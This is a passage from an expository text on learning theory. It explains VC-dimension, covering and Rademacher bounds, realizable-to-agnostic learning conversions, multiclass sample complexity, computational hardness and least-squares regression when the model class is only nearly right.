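where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. The growth function therefore doubles with each new point up to m = d and grows only polynomially afterwards. For intervals on a line, d is 2, and ten points have at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 labellings out of a conceivable 1,024.

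The proof shows that the number of labellings a class produces on a set of points is at most the number of subsets it shatters, meaning subsets it can label in every possible way. If some rules disagree on a point, the class can be split into the rules that label it 1 and those that label it 0. Each half produces fewer labellings than the whole, so by induction the claim holds for each half. If both halves shatter the same subset, the whole class shatters that subset both with and without the point, so it shatters at least as many subsets as the two halves combined. No shattered subset has more than d points, so the number of labellings is at most the sum above.

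A union bound over labellings can't be applied directly, because the labellings depend on the sample and a rule's true risk depends on points outside it. We can get around this by introducing a second sample of m examples that the learner never sees. If some rule fits the first sample but has true risk above ε, and m is at least 8/ε, then that rule makes at least εm/2 errors on the second sample with probability at least 1/2. So the probability that such a rule exists is at most twice the probability that some rule makes no errors on the first sample and at least εm/2 on the second.

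Now pair up the examples of the two samples and swap each pair on a fair coin flip. All 2m examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping changes no probabilities. For a fixed labelling of the 2m points, the chance that the coin flips put every error in the second sample is at most 2^(−εm/2). There are at most Γ(2m) labellings, so the union bound gives

Pr(some rule with risk above ε fits the sample) ≤ 2Γ(2m)·2^(−εm/2).

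Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues used this bound in their 1989 paper. For the class of all real thresholds, Γ(2m) is 2m + 1, and about 4,130 examples suffice at ε = δ = 0.01. That is more than 461, but the guarantee covers any threshold that fits the sample, not only the highest.

As with a finite class, realizability guarantees that some rule fits. Without it, a similar swapping argument compares the error rates on the two samples. Sutherland derives from it that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error of ERM is at most

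√(2d(ln(m/d) + 1)/m) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/m).

For a linear classifier with nine inputs and an offset, d is 10, and 100,000 examples bring ERM within about 5.5 percentage points of the best such classifier with 99% probability. The logarithm is not always necessary. Mathiasen and colleagues note that in the realizable case, the uniform convergence analysis of ERM does not give the optimal rate of d/m, which other learners attain. Other problems use different dimensions, such as the Natarajan and DS dimensions for more than two labels, the eluder dimension for bandits and the spanning capacity for policy classes.

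### Covering the class with a finite net

Counting labellings does not help with real-valued functions, which can take infinitely many values even at one point. But functions with similar predictions have similar losses, so a finite set of representatives may be enough. An η-cover, or net, is a finite set such that every member of the class lies within distance η of some element. The covering number N(η) is the size of the smallest η-cover, and ln N(η) replaces ln|H|.

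Take the linear functions f(x) = w·x in d dimensions, where neither the weight vector w nor the input x is longer than 1. If two weight vectors are within η of each other, their predictions differ by at most η at every input. It is therefore enough to cover the unit ball of weight vectors. Choose points in the ball that are more than η apart until no further point fits. Every point of the ball is then within η of a chosen one, so the chosen points form a net. The balls of radius η/2 around them do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + η/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (2/η + 1)^d of them, and hence at most (3/η)^d when η is at most 1. A similar comparison shows that no net has fewer than (1/η)^d points, so

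d ln(1/η) ≤ ln N(η) ≤ d ln(3/η).

With ten dimensions and η = 0.01, ln N is between 46 and 57. Making the net ten times finer adds only 23, so the dimension matters much more than the precision. Storing each parameter of a network in 16 bits also defines a grid, which adds 16 ln 2, or about 11, to ln N per parameter. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) accordingly describes covering bounds over a fixed set of weights as vacuous for deep networks.

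### What a net does to realizability

A net over an infinite class rarely contains the truth. If the true weight vector is an arbitrary point in the ball, the net is only guaranteed to contain a vector within η of it. Realizability then holds only approximately for the net, and whether this matters depends on the loss and on how the learner uses the data.

With the squared loss, it hardly matters if the net omits the regression function f*. Some function in the net is within η of f* at every input, so its expected loss exceeds that of f* by at most η², which is 1/m when η = 1/√m. For ten dimensions and m = 100,000 examples, ln N is then at most 69, so the estimation error is of order 69/100,000, and the net adds only about 1/100,000.

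Replacing the real thresholds with a grid is much riskier for elimination, which discards every rule that errs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true cut-off is 0.305, and the grid has a spacing of 0.01. The nearest candidates, 0.30 and 0.31, each mislabel 0.5% of inputs. The chance that any candidate fits all 1,000 examples in a sample is about 1.3%, so the learner will almost certainly discard every candidate. A grid of 50,000 cut-offs would solve the problem here, since its nearest member fits all 1,000 examples at least 99% of the time, and ln|H| would rise only from 4.6 to 10.8.

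Replacing the class with a finite grid of thresholds relies on knowing how the inputs are distributed. Whatever grid the learner fixes, some distribution puts all its inputs between two neighbouring cut-offs. Any two different thresholds disagree on some input, so their uniform distance is 1, and no finite net of radius below 1 covers all thresholds in that distance. The growth function avoids this problem because it works with the points that actually occur. Under realizability, the labellings that the full class produces on those points always include the true one.

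The log loss causes a different problem because it has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives probability q to the outcome that occurs incurs a loss of ln(1/q). Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.4% and the allowed forecasts are 0%, 1%, 2% and so on. The nearest forecast is 0%, which is off by only 0.004, but its expected loss is infinite. Shifting the grid to 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5% leaves every probability within 0.005 of a forecast and limits the extra expected loss to about 0.005. Sutherland's net argument needs a bounded loss that changes at most in proportion to the change in the prediction. Logistic regression satisfies both conditions if the weights and inputs are bounded, but not otherwise.

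### Correlation with random noise

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match pure noise. Given inputs x₁, …, x_m, attach to each an independent random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity of a class F on these inputs is

Rad(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/m) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

A single function has Rademacher complexity 0, because its values are fixed before the random signs are drawn. The class of all functions with values ±1 has complexity 1, because for any draw of signs, some member matches all of them. The signs come from the second-sample argument, where swapping a pair of examples reverses the sign of the difference between their losses. This argument shows that the largest gap by which true risk exceeds empirical risk, over all rules in the class, is on average at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses.

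For the linear class above, the weight vector that best matches the signs points in the direction of Σ σᵢxᵢ, so the supremum is the length of that sum divided by m. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms in the expected squared length cancel, leaving the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, which is at most m. The complexity is therefore at most 1/√m in any dimension, or 0.01 with 10,000 examples. The covering argument gives an error of order √(d ln m/m), which exceeds 1 at the same sample size when d is above about 1,100. Rademacher complexity gives a better bound here because it depends on the length of the weight vector rather than the number of weights.

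Rademacher complexity gives no useful bound for a class that can fit any labels. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recounts the 2016 finding by Zhang and colleagues that convolutional networks can fit images with random labels, yet still generalize well when trained on real labels. A class that fits random labels has a Rademacher complexity near its maximum, so the resulting bound guarantees nothing about error on new data.

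### Weighting the rules

Wilson argues that the fault lies in penalizing the whole class for what its worst members could do. The alternative is to give each rule h in a countable class a weight p(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and to fix the weights before seeing the data. The proof of the finite-class bound gave every rule an equal share of the failure probability δ. If rule h instead receives the share δp(h), Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

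L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

Equal weights of 1/|H| bring back ln|H|. Unequal weights let the class be infinite, and each rule then pays only for its own weight.

If a rule h with weight p(h) fits the sample perfectly, then by the elimination argument its error is at most (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ. The true rule always fits, so a learner that returns the heaviest rule that fits gets this guarantee with the true rule's weight in place of p(h). Realizability is therefore a matter of degree, because a true rule with a tiny weight is in the class but gives no useful guarantee at any practical sample size.

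A rule's description length gives it a natural weight, 2^(−length). If no rule's binary description is the beginning of another's, these weights add up to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. A rule with a 200-bit description that fits 10,000 examples has an error of at most 1.4% with probability 99%, even if the class contains every computer program. For a 20,000-bit rule, the bound exceeds 100%.

A total weight of 1 can be divided among whole subclasses in the same way. Sutherland gives the k-th subclass the weight 6/(π²k²). A learner who does not know that the truth is a polynomial of degree 10 can search all degrees, which adds about 5 to the logarithm in the bound. Polynomials of all degrees together have infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size works for every target, and the number of examples needed depends on which polynomial is true.

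PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a learner that draws its rule at random from a distribution Q. They replace ln(1/p(h)) with the divergence of Q from the prior weights. This divergence is small if many similar rules do equally well.

### Can uniform convergence explain deep networks?

These bounds can be informative for networks with more parameters than examples, but doubts remain about uniform convergence, the method behind most of them. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks on handwritten digits and found that two well-known bounds grew with the sample size while the test error fell. They also constructed problems in which gradient descent returns only classifiers with test error below ε, yet the tightest two-sided uniform convergence bound over just those classifiers is at least 1 − ε.

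In their simplest problem, each input has a few informative coordinates and many noisy ones. The trained linear classifier learns the right direction, along with traces of the noise in its training examples that barely affect new inputs. But if we reverse the noise in the training set, the classifier gets every example wrong, even though the reversed set was exactly as likely a sample as the original. Uniform convergence has to hold for all these classifiers on the same large collection of samples, and that collection cannot leave out every classifier's bad sample. The result does not rule out one-sided bounds, or uniform convergence bounds that succeed when training includes explicit regularization.

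Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*) replied that the learned classifier need not belong to a class with uniform convergence. They bound its risk using a surrogate that does, such as a version of the classifier with the noise removed.

Later work has produced much tighter bounds. Wilson cites a compression bound that guarantees at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, for a model with millions of parameters. For language models trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) obtained informative bounds by storing each parameter in 4 bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to about 1 bit per parameter. Its method trains a student model on text the student generates, and a teacher model chooses which samples the student learns from. The description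 of the student records only those choices. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the leading term of the penalty on the loss per token falls from about 1.5 to 0.4, and the bound tightens as models grow.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cautions that such guarantees hold for the compressed model and not necessarily for the original. Likewise, Qiu and colleagues' guarantee holds for the student and not necessarily for its teacher. In *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), Göring, Zhang and colleagues bound the error of the original network using held-out data. They retrain the network with part of the sample left out, then classify the omitted examples by their nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. The bound adds up the error of this classifier, its disagreement with the retrained network, and the retrained network's disagreement with the original.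 On CIFAR-10 it comes within 8.0 percentage points of the test error. The bound needs no measure of the size of the class, because a concentration inequality is enough for a rule fixed before the held-out examples are seen.

### A class that is learnable without uniform convergence

*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) presents an example from Benedek and Itai in which uniform convergence fails completely but learning is trivial. The learner knows that the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The class contains the rule that labels the whole interval 1 and, for every finite set of points, the rule that labels those points 1 and everything else 0. The true labels come from one of these rules.

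The learner needs only one example. If the label is 1, it outputs the rule that labels everything 1. If the label is 0, it outputs the rule that labels everything 0, which is in the class because it corresponds to the empty set. When the truth is the whole interval, the label is always 1 and the output is correct. When the truth is a finite set, a uniform draw lands in that set with probability zero, so the label is 0 with probability one and the output has zero true risk.

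Uniform convergence fails at every sample size. If the truth is the whole interval, the rule that labels only the sampled points 1 has an empirical risk of 0 and a true risk of 1. ERM may return this rule, so ERM itself can fail, as does the usual analysis of it. The learner above succeeds because every finite set is at distance zero from the empty set under the uniform distribution. The empty set and the whole interval therefore cover the class, and one of them always has zero true risk.

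This shortcut depends on knowing the distribution. The finite sets can label any collection of points in every possible way, so the class has infinite VC dimension. If the inputs could come from any distribution, no learner would succeed, by the no-free-lunch argument. Sutherland states the general theorem for binary classification, which is that when the learner must work for every distribution, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and exactly when it has uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that this does not conflict with Nagarajan and Kolter's result, because a property can be necessary for learning under every distribution and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

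Uniform convergence is therefore always sufficient for ERM to learn, but it is necessary only in some settings, most famously binary classification under arbitrary distributions. Even its sufficiency assumes the learner is free to use ERM. Hopkins and colleagues point out that some classes with uniform convergence are no longer learnable if the learner must also keep its training data private.

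## Can every class that is learnable with the truth inside it be learned without it, and at what cost?

In binary classification, every class that is learnable with the truth inside it is also learnable without it. When a learner must handle every distribution, the PAC learnable classes are exactly those with uniform convergence, which is enough for ERM to learn agnostically.

This proof fails wherever uniform convergence fails, as it does for Benedek and Itai's class of finite sets under a known distribution. Hopkins and colleagues found that theorists had proved similar equivalences for regression, classification with many labels, private learning and other settings, usually with a different method for each. Their proof converts any realizable learner directly into an agnostic one.

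### The conversion

Let A be any learner that succeeds when the class H contains the truth. The agnostic learner has three steps:

1. Draw a sample of inputs without labels, and a separate sample of labelled examples.
2. For each way that some rule in H labels the unlabelled inputs, run A on the inputs with those labels. Collect the outputs.
3. Return the collected rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled sample.

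Let h* be the best rule in H. One labelling in step 2 is the one h* gives, and in that run A receives the same data it would if h* were the truth. The realizable guarantee therefore applies, and with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the run returns a rule h′ that disagrees with h* on at most ε/2 of inputs. On the real labels, h′ can then err at most ε/2 more often than h*. The learner cannot identify which run produced h′, but there are finitely many candidates, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound suffice to find one that is nearly as good.

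The argument doesn't use uniform convergence over H. The candidates need to include a good approximation to h*, which is fixed before the learner draws the unlabelled inputs, but not to every rule in H at the same time. Hopkins and colleagues call such a random collection a non-uniform cover. In Benedek and Itai's example, a single unlabelled input has two possible labels, which give the two candidates the class needs.

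For real thresholds, let A return the highest cut-off that fits. With ε = δ = 0.01, A must reach error 0.005 with probability 99.5%, which takes 1,058 inputs. Thresholds can label these inputs in 1,059 ways, so step 3 chooses among 1,059 candidates. Estimating all their errors to within ε/4 takes about 1.04 million labelled examples. Almost all the data is therefore used to compare imperfect rules rather than to find the candidates.

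If A needs n(ε, δ) examples, the conversion needs n(ε/2, δ/2) unlabelled inputs. These have at most 2^n labellings, so a labelled sample of order (n(ε/2, δ/2) + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough. If H has VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma shows there are far fewer labellings, and the labelled sample falls to order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². The standard uniform convergence analysis gives the same bound, and a finer argument removes the log(1/ε) factor.

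Replacing the selection in step 3 with another procedure can give the final learner other properties, such as differential privacy, which requires that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the learner's output. With a private selection step, the conversion protects the labelled data but still needs some public unlabelled inputs. *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) removes this need and turns a private realizable learner into a private agnostic one with about d/ε² extra examples, even when the privacy requirement is strict. Agnostic learning needs about that many examples even without privacy.

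### The extra logarithm in ERM

To measure how much realizability helps, we need to know the best possible rate under it. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that, for a class of VC dimension d, every learner needs at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the worst case. The classical analysis of ERM gives an upper bound of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, and for some classes ERM does need the extra log(1/ε) factor.

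Suppose there are a hundred equally likely inputs. The class contains the rule that labels everything 0 and, for each input, the rule that labels only that input 1. Its VC dimension is 1. Suppose the truth is the all-0 rule and we want an error below 1%. ERM may return any rule that fits the sample, including one that labels an unseen input 1, which has an error of exactly 1%. To rule this out, the sample must contain all hundred inputs, which takes about 920 examples for a 99% chance. A learner that returns the all-0 rule until it sees a 1 needs only 459 examples for the same chance of success, whichever rule in the class is true.

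In this example, choosing better among the rules that fit the sample solves the problem. In 2016, Steve Hanneke found a method that attains the lower bound up to a constant factor for every class. It takes a majority vote over classifiers trained on many overlapping subsamples. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove that a much simpler vote is enough. Their method splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains any consistent classifier on each, and takes the majority label.

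The majority errs on an input only if at least two of the three classifiers do. Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier trained on one block errs at x. One classifier's expected error is the average of p(x), but two independent classifiers both err at x with probability p(x)². In the example, suppose each classifier wrongly assigns the label 1 to one unseen input, which is equally likely to be any of the hundred inputs. Then p(x) is 1/100 and each classifier has an error of 1%. Since there are three pairs of classifiers, the majority's expected error is at most 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%.

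Rawal and Zhivotovskiy also bound the higher moments of this overlap, and conclude that the majority's error is at most 10⁷(d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the sample size. The constant comes from the proof technique, so the theorem shows how the error scales but gives no useful bound for samples of a few thousand.

### The best rate for any L*

An older route to the optimal rate, by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, uses the one-inclusion graph. For n fixed inputs, the graph has one vertex for each labelling that the class gives them, and an edge joins any two labellings that differ at a single input. A learner that knows all but one of the labels has either one possible completion, which is correct, or two, which are joined by an edge. To choose between two, the learner gives every edge a direction in advance and predicts the labelling the edge points to. Over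 all n choices of the hidden label, the number of errors it makes is the number of edges that point away from the true labelling.

For thresholds, the graph is a path of n + 1 labellings. If all edges point the same way along the path, at most one edge leaves each labelling, so the learner errs on at most one of the n inputs. For a class of VC dimension d, any set of k labellings has at most dk edges among them. The edges can therefore be directed so that at most d leave each labelling, which bounds the expected error by d/n.

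Without realizability, the true labelling may not be a vertex of this graph. Long handled this by directing the edges of the whole cube of 2^n labellings. If the best rule in the class makes k mistakes on the n inputs, at most 15(d + k) edges leave the true labelling in Long's construction. When the best rule errs on 10% of inputs, this bound is larger than n, the total number of edges at each labelling, so it guarantees nothing.

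Mathiasen and colleagues reduce the factor on k from 15 to 1. They choose a random half of the inputs, find the rule in the class that best fits the labels on that half, and use it to predict the label of an input outside that half. The two ends of an edge differ only at that input, so they lead to the same fitted rule, which agrees with exactly one of them there. Averaging over random halves gives each edge a fractional direction. The total weight leaving a labelling is at most k plus a term that measures how well the class can fit random noise. Further steps turn the fractions into definite directions and shrink the noise term, so that at most k + 120√(dk) + 7,202d edges leave any labelling.

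This bounds the average number of mistakes, and some one-inclusion learners that do well on average still fail badly too often. Mathiasen and colleagues therefore average the predictions of learners trained on successively longer parts of the sample, then use held-out data to choose the cut-off that turns the average into a label. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting classifier satisfies

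L(ĥ) − L* ≤ C(√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n)

for a universal constant C, at every value of L* and without knowing L* or δ. The lower bound has the same form, so this August 2026 theorem settles the price of missing realizability for binary classes, up to constants. It extends the pattern found for finite classes, where the sample size grows by a factor of about 1 + L*/ε. The proof's constant is again enormous, in the hundreds of millions.

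ERM is optimal when L* is a fixed constant but becomes suboptimal as L* shrinks. Its bound has an extra factor of √log(1/L*) in the first term and log(n/d) in the second. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* reports a 2024 result by Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy that every proper learner is suboptimal to some degree as L* shrinks. The classifier of Mathiasen and colleagues generally lies outside the class, so their learner is improper.

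### Clean labels and undefined rules

Labels can be free of noise even when the class does not contain the truth. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, show that how much this helps depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. If K is infinite, as it is for real thresholds, noise-free labels don't remove the 1/ε² term. If K is finite, about K^(1/3)d^(2/3)/ε examples suffice for a fixed δ, ignoring logarithms, and some classes need that many.

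The gain comes from memorization, because once the learner has seen an input, it knows that input's label and can be uncertain only about unseen inputs. When two rules differ on few inputs, a moderate sample covers most of the probability on those inputs. With d = 1, K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 1,000 examples, compared with 10,000 for 1/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms.

Another variant lets a rule be undefined on some inputs. A linear classifier might give no label to points close to its boundary, to express the assumption that positive and negative points are well separated. In the agnostic version, an undefined prediction counts as a mistake. ERM may fail for such partial classes even when their VC dimension d is finite. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, constructs a deterministic learner that needs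 only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, the same as for ordinary classes. The best earlier bound had an additional log²(d/ε) factor. Zou shows that partial classes fit random noise no better than ordinary ones do, which is enough for the learner to work although it doesn't imply uniform convergence.

### Many labels

With more than two labels, ERM can fail even under realizability. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each set A of inputs, the class has a rule that labels every input in A with the set's own name, "A", and every other input "none". If the truth is "none" everywhere, ERM may choose the rule for the set of all inputs outside the sample, which fits the sample but is wrong on almost every new input. The class is still easy to learn with a learner that predicts "none" until a set's name appears as a label, and then outputs the rule for that set. This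 learner needs 459 examples at ε = δ = 0.01.

The Natarajan dimension and the DS dimension both generalize the VC dimension. The Natarajan dimension is the largest number of inputs for which one can choose two labels per input so that the class produces every combination of the choices. The DS dimension, named after Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, has a weaker condition. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class produces some nonempty finite set of labellings where, for each labelling and each input, another labelling in the set differs from it only at that input.

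For example, suppose one input can be labelled a, b or c, another can be labelled 1, 2 or 3, and the class produces only the six labellings a1, a2, b2, b3, c3 and c1. Each labelling has a neighbour that differs only in the letter and another that differs only in the number, so the DS dimension is 2. But no two letters share two numbers, so the Natarajan dimension is 1. If the true labelling is drawn uniformly from the six and the learner sees only the letter, two numbers remain equally likely, and any guess is wrong at least half of the time. This is why the DS dimension limits learning. When there are only two labels, both dimensions equal the VC dimension.

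Even with infinitely many labels, finite DS dimension characterizes learnability both with and without realizability, so the two are still equivalent. David, Moran and Yehudayoff proved this equivalence by compressing the sample to a few examples from which the learner can reconstruct the remaining labels. The three-step conversion does not prove it in this case, because step 2 could require infinitely many runs.

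The price of dropping the assumption is where the two dimensions separate. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, proves that under realizability the optimal sample size is of order

(DS + log(1/δ))/ε,

which removes a factor of √DS that had separated the best upper and lower bounds. Without realizability it is, up to logarithms,

DS/ε + (Nat + log(1/δ))/ε².

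The Natarajan dimension is multiplied by 1/ε², but the DS dimension only by 1/ε. If the DS dimension is 100 and the Natarajan dimension is 1, the terms DS/ε and Nat/ε² are equal at ε = 0.01. For any larger ε, learning such a class takes about the same number of samples whether or not it contains the truth, for fixed δ and ignoring logarithmic factors.

*Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) gives the learner behind the agnostic bound. The learner first finds a short list of candidate labels for each input, which takes about DS/ε examples. It then chooses among the listed labels. Because the list is short, the Natarajan dimension governs how many examples this second step needs.

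Cohen and colleagues require that whenever a rule in the class is right, the list almost always contains its label. It isn't enough for the list to miss the true label less often than the best rule does. Suppose the label is 0 a third of the time and otherwise uniform over 1 to 1,000, and the class contains only constant rules. The best rule, "always 0", errs two thirds of the time, while the list of all labels from 1 to 1,000 misses the true label only a third of the time. But any classifier that picks one label from that list errs more than 99.9% of the time.

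As in the binary case, the excess error depends on L*, the error of the best rule in the class. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* finds that the optimal excess error is of order √(L*·Nat/n) + DS/n at every fixed L*, up to logarithmic factors. The proof checker Lean has verified the paper's main theorems.

### A real-valued class that needs the truth

The equivalence between realizable and agnostic learnability fails for real-valued predictions. Hopkins and colleagues prove that for any continuous loss that is zero only when the prediction equals the label, some class is learnable under realizability but not agnostically. Their construction encodes each function's identity in its values.

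Here is one way to do it. Let the inputs be 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every function g from the inputs to {0, 1}, let c(g) be the sum of g(i)/3^i over all i, a number between 0 and 1/2 that is different for every g. The class consists of the functions

f_g(x) = g(x) + 0.01·c(g).

Under realizability, a single example is enough. From a label such as 1.00123, the learner can read that g(x) is 1 and recover c(g) exactly, and c(g) determines g everywhere.

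Now suppose the true labels are just g(x), without the small addition. The function f_g is within 0.005 of the truth at every input, but the labels no longer contain c(g), so the learner has to work out an arbitrary function from its values on the sample. With m examples and 2m equally likely inputs, the no-free-lunch argument gives an expected absolute error of at least 1/4 for some g. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number brings the class as close to the truth as we like without helping the learner.

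Hopkins and colleagues show that, for broad families of losses, this kind of coding is essentially the only obstacle. If a class remains learnable after its values are rounded to a grid, it is agnostically learnable, though sometimes with a weaker guarantee. For the squared loss, their theorem guarantees an error of at most 2L* + ε instead of L* + ε, because the squared difference satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2. For some losses that satisfy the inequality only up to a factor, no learner can avoid that factor.

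### Learning curves for one distribution

The rates above describe the worst distribution for each sample size. A learning curve instead follows one fixed distribution as the sample grows, and the constants in its rate may depend on that distribution. Hanneke and Moran determine the best possible learning curves for every binary class without assuming realizability, extending a 2021 theory by Bousquet and colleagues that assumed realizability.

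The answer depends on two kinds of infinite tree. In a Littlestone tree, each node is an input with one branch for the label 0 and one for the label 1, and for every finite path from the root, some rule in the class gives all the labels along it. Thresholds on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree, because a binary search can always test another point between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Thresholds on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on do not, because a label of 1 at an input x means the cut-off is at most x, which leaves only finitely many candidates. A VCL tree is similar, but each node is a set of inputs, with one input at the root, two in each node at the next level and so on, and a branch for every labelling of the set.

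| Class | Best curve when the class contains the truth | Best curve for the excess error otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least two rules | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

The entry e^(−o(n)) means a learner can achieve e^(−n/log n), or any other rate whose exponent grows more slowly than n, but cannot guarantee e^(−cn) with a positive constant c for each distribution. The entry o(n^(−1/2)) means the excess error shrinks faster than 1/√n under every distribution, but no single faster rate holds for all of them.

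The same trees determine the learning rate with and without realizability, so dropping the assumption never moves a class to a different row of the table. The rate for thresholds on the whole numbers slows slightly, from exponential to nearly exponential. The rate for thresholds on the real numbers slows much more, from 1/n to just faster than 1/√n.

### The price in computation

None of these results guarantees a fast algorithm. The three-step conversion runs the realizable learner once for every labelling of the unlabelled sample. Linear classifiers with nine inputs and an offset can label 1,000 points in general position in about 5 × 10²¹ ways. At a billion runs per second, these runs would take more than 160,000 years.

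Linear classifiers, or halfspaces, show that the conversion is slow partly because the learning problem itself is hard. If some halfspace fits the sample perfectly, each example is a linear inequality in the weights, and linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time. If none does, the learner must choose which examples to misclassify. Hopkins and colleagues cite the result that agnostic learning of halfspaces is NP-hard, and conclude that no conversion as general as theirs can be efficient unless P = NP.

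That hardness result applies only to proper learners, which must return a halfspace. It doesn't rule out an improper learner that competes with the best halfspace by returning a different kind of rule. Evidence that improper learning is hard rests on assumptions that certain problems are hard on average, which are stronger than P ≠ NP.

The assumed hardness of learning parity with noise is evidence against any efficient general method for converting learners that need the truth in their class into learners that don't, even if the new learners can output rules outside the class. A parity rule labels each input by whether a secret subset of its bits contains an odd number of 1s. With clean labels, each example is a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination finds the subset quickly. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can find it when each label is flipped with probability 0.1,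 for example.

An efficient conversion, applied to Gaussian elimination, would give an efficient agnostic learner for parities. The best error on the noisy labels is 0.1, so with ε = 0.08 the learner would return a rule with a noisy error of at most 0.18. Under random label noise, a rule that disagrees with the true parity on a fraction R of inputs has a noisy error of 0.1 + 0.8R, so this rule would disagree on at most 10% of inputs. We can test whether a bit belongs to the secret subset by flipping it in a random input and checking whether the prediction changes. The predictions before and after the flip are both correct at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over many random inputs gives the answer for each bit. The argument covers improper learners because it doesn't depend on the form of the rule. But it concerns parities and a conversion that works for every class, so it does not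 show that halfspaces in particular are hard to learn improperly.

Boosting, which combines many weak rules into an accurate one, also needs more examples without realizability. Under realizability, the AdaBoost algorithm needs a weak learner that beats guessing by a margin γ, and calls it on the order of log(n)/γ² times for n examples. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2026) studies the agnostic version, where the number of examples must grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Among earlier algorithms, the one that came close to this minimum called the weak learner exponentially many times, and the faster ones needed at least 1/(γε) times as many examples.

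Their new algorithm also comes close to the minimum, and its running time is polynomial in n if the other parameters are fixed. But if the weak learner uses m₀ examples per call, the bound on the number of calls is of order n^(m₀+3). With m₀ = 10 and n = 1,000, n^(m₀+3) is 10³⁹. The weak learner must also work with arbitrary labels, so the method assumes an efficient solution to a weaker form of the agnostic problem.

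## What goes wrong in regression when the class is only nearly right?

When the class F contains the regression function f*, least squares (ERM with the squared loss) has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, and a target function that does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. Both advantages can disappear when F contains only a function close to f*.

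### The identity behind least squares

As before, the expected squared loss of a function f is the label noise plus E[(f − f*)²]. The noise is the same for every function, so the second term is exactly the amount by which the expected loss of f exceeds that of f*. If F contains f*, then f* is its best member, and this term is the excess loss of f.

The identity also limits the effect of luck. Suppose that labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1. On any example, the loss of f minus that of f* factors into (f − f*)(f + f* − 2y), and the second factor is never larger than 2 in absolute value. The variance of the loss difference is therefore at most 4E[(f − f*)²], which is four times its mean. A function with a small excess loss has a loss difference that hardly fluctuates, so Bernstein's inequality gives a fast rate. Foster and Rakhlin show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the least-squares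 function f̂ satisfies

E[(f̂ − f*)²] ≤ 28 ln(|F|/δ)/(3n).

Noisy labels do not slow the rate at which this bound shrinks. For a million functions and δ = 0.01, 17,193 examples reduce it to 0.01. The earlier bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use f*, requires 382,277.

At every input x, f*(x) minimizes the expected loss. So f* is the best member of F under every distribution of inputs, and a learner that trains on one distribution and predicts on another is still trying to learn the right function.

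### The step that fails

Now suppose that F lacks f*, and let f₀ be the member with the lowest expected loss. The excess loss of f is

E[(f − f*)²] − E[(f₀ − f*)²] = E[(f − f₀)²] + 2E[(f − f₀)(f₀ − f*)].

If f₀ were equal to f*, the last term would be zero. Otherwise it can be negative and cancel almost all of E[(f − f₀)²], so a function far from f₀ can have nearly the same loss as f₀. The loss difference then has a large variance but a small mean, so the argument for the fast rate fails.

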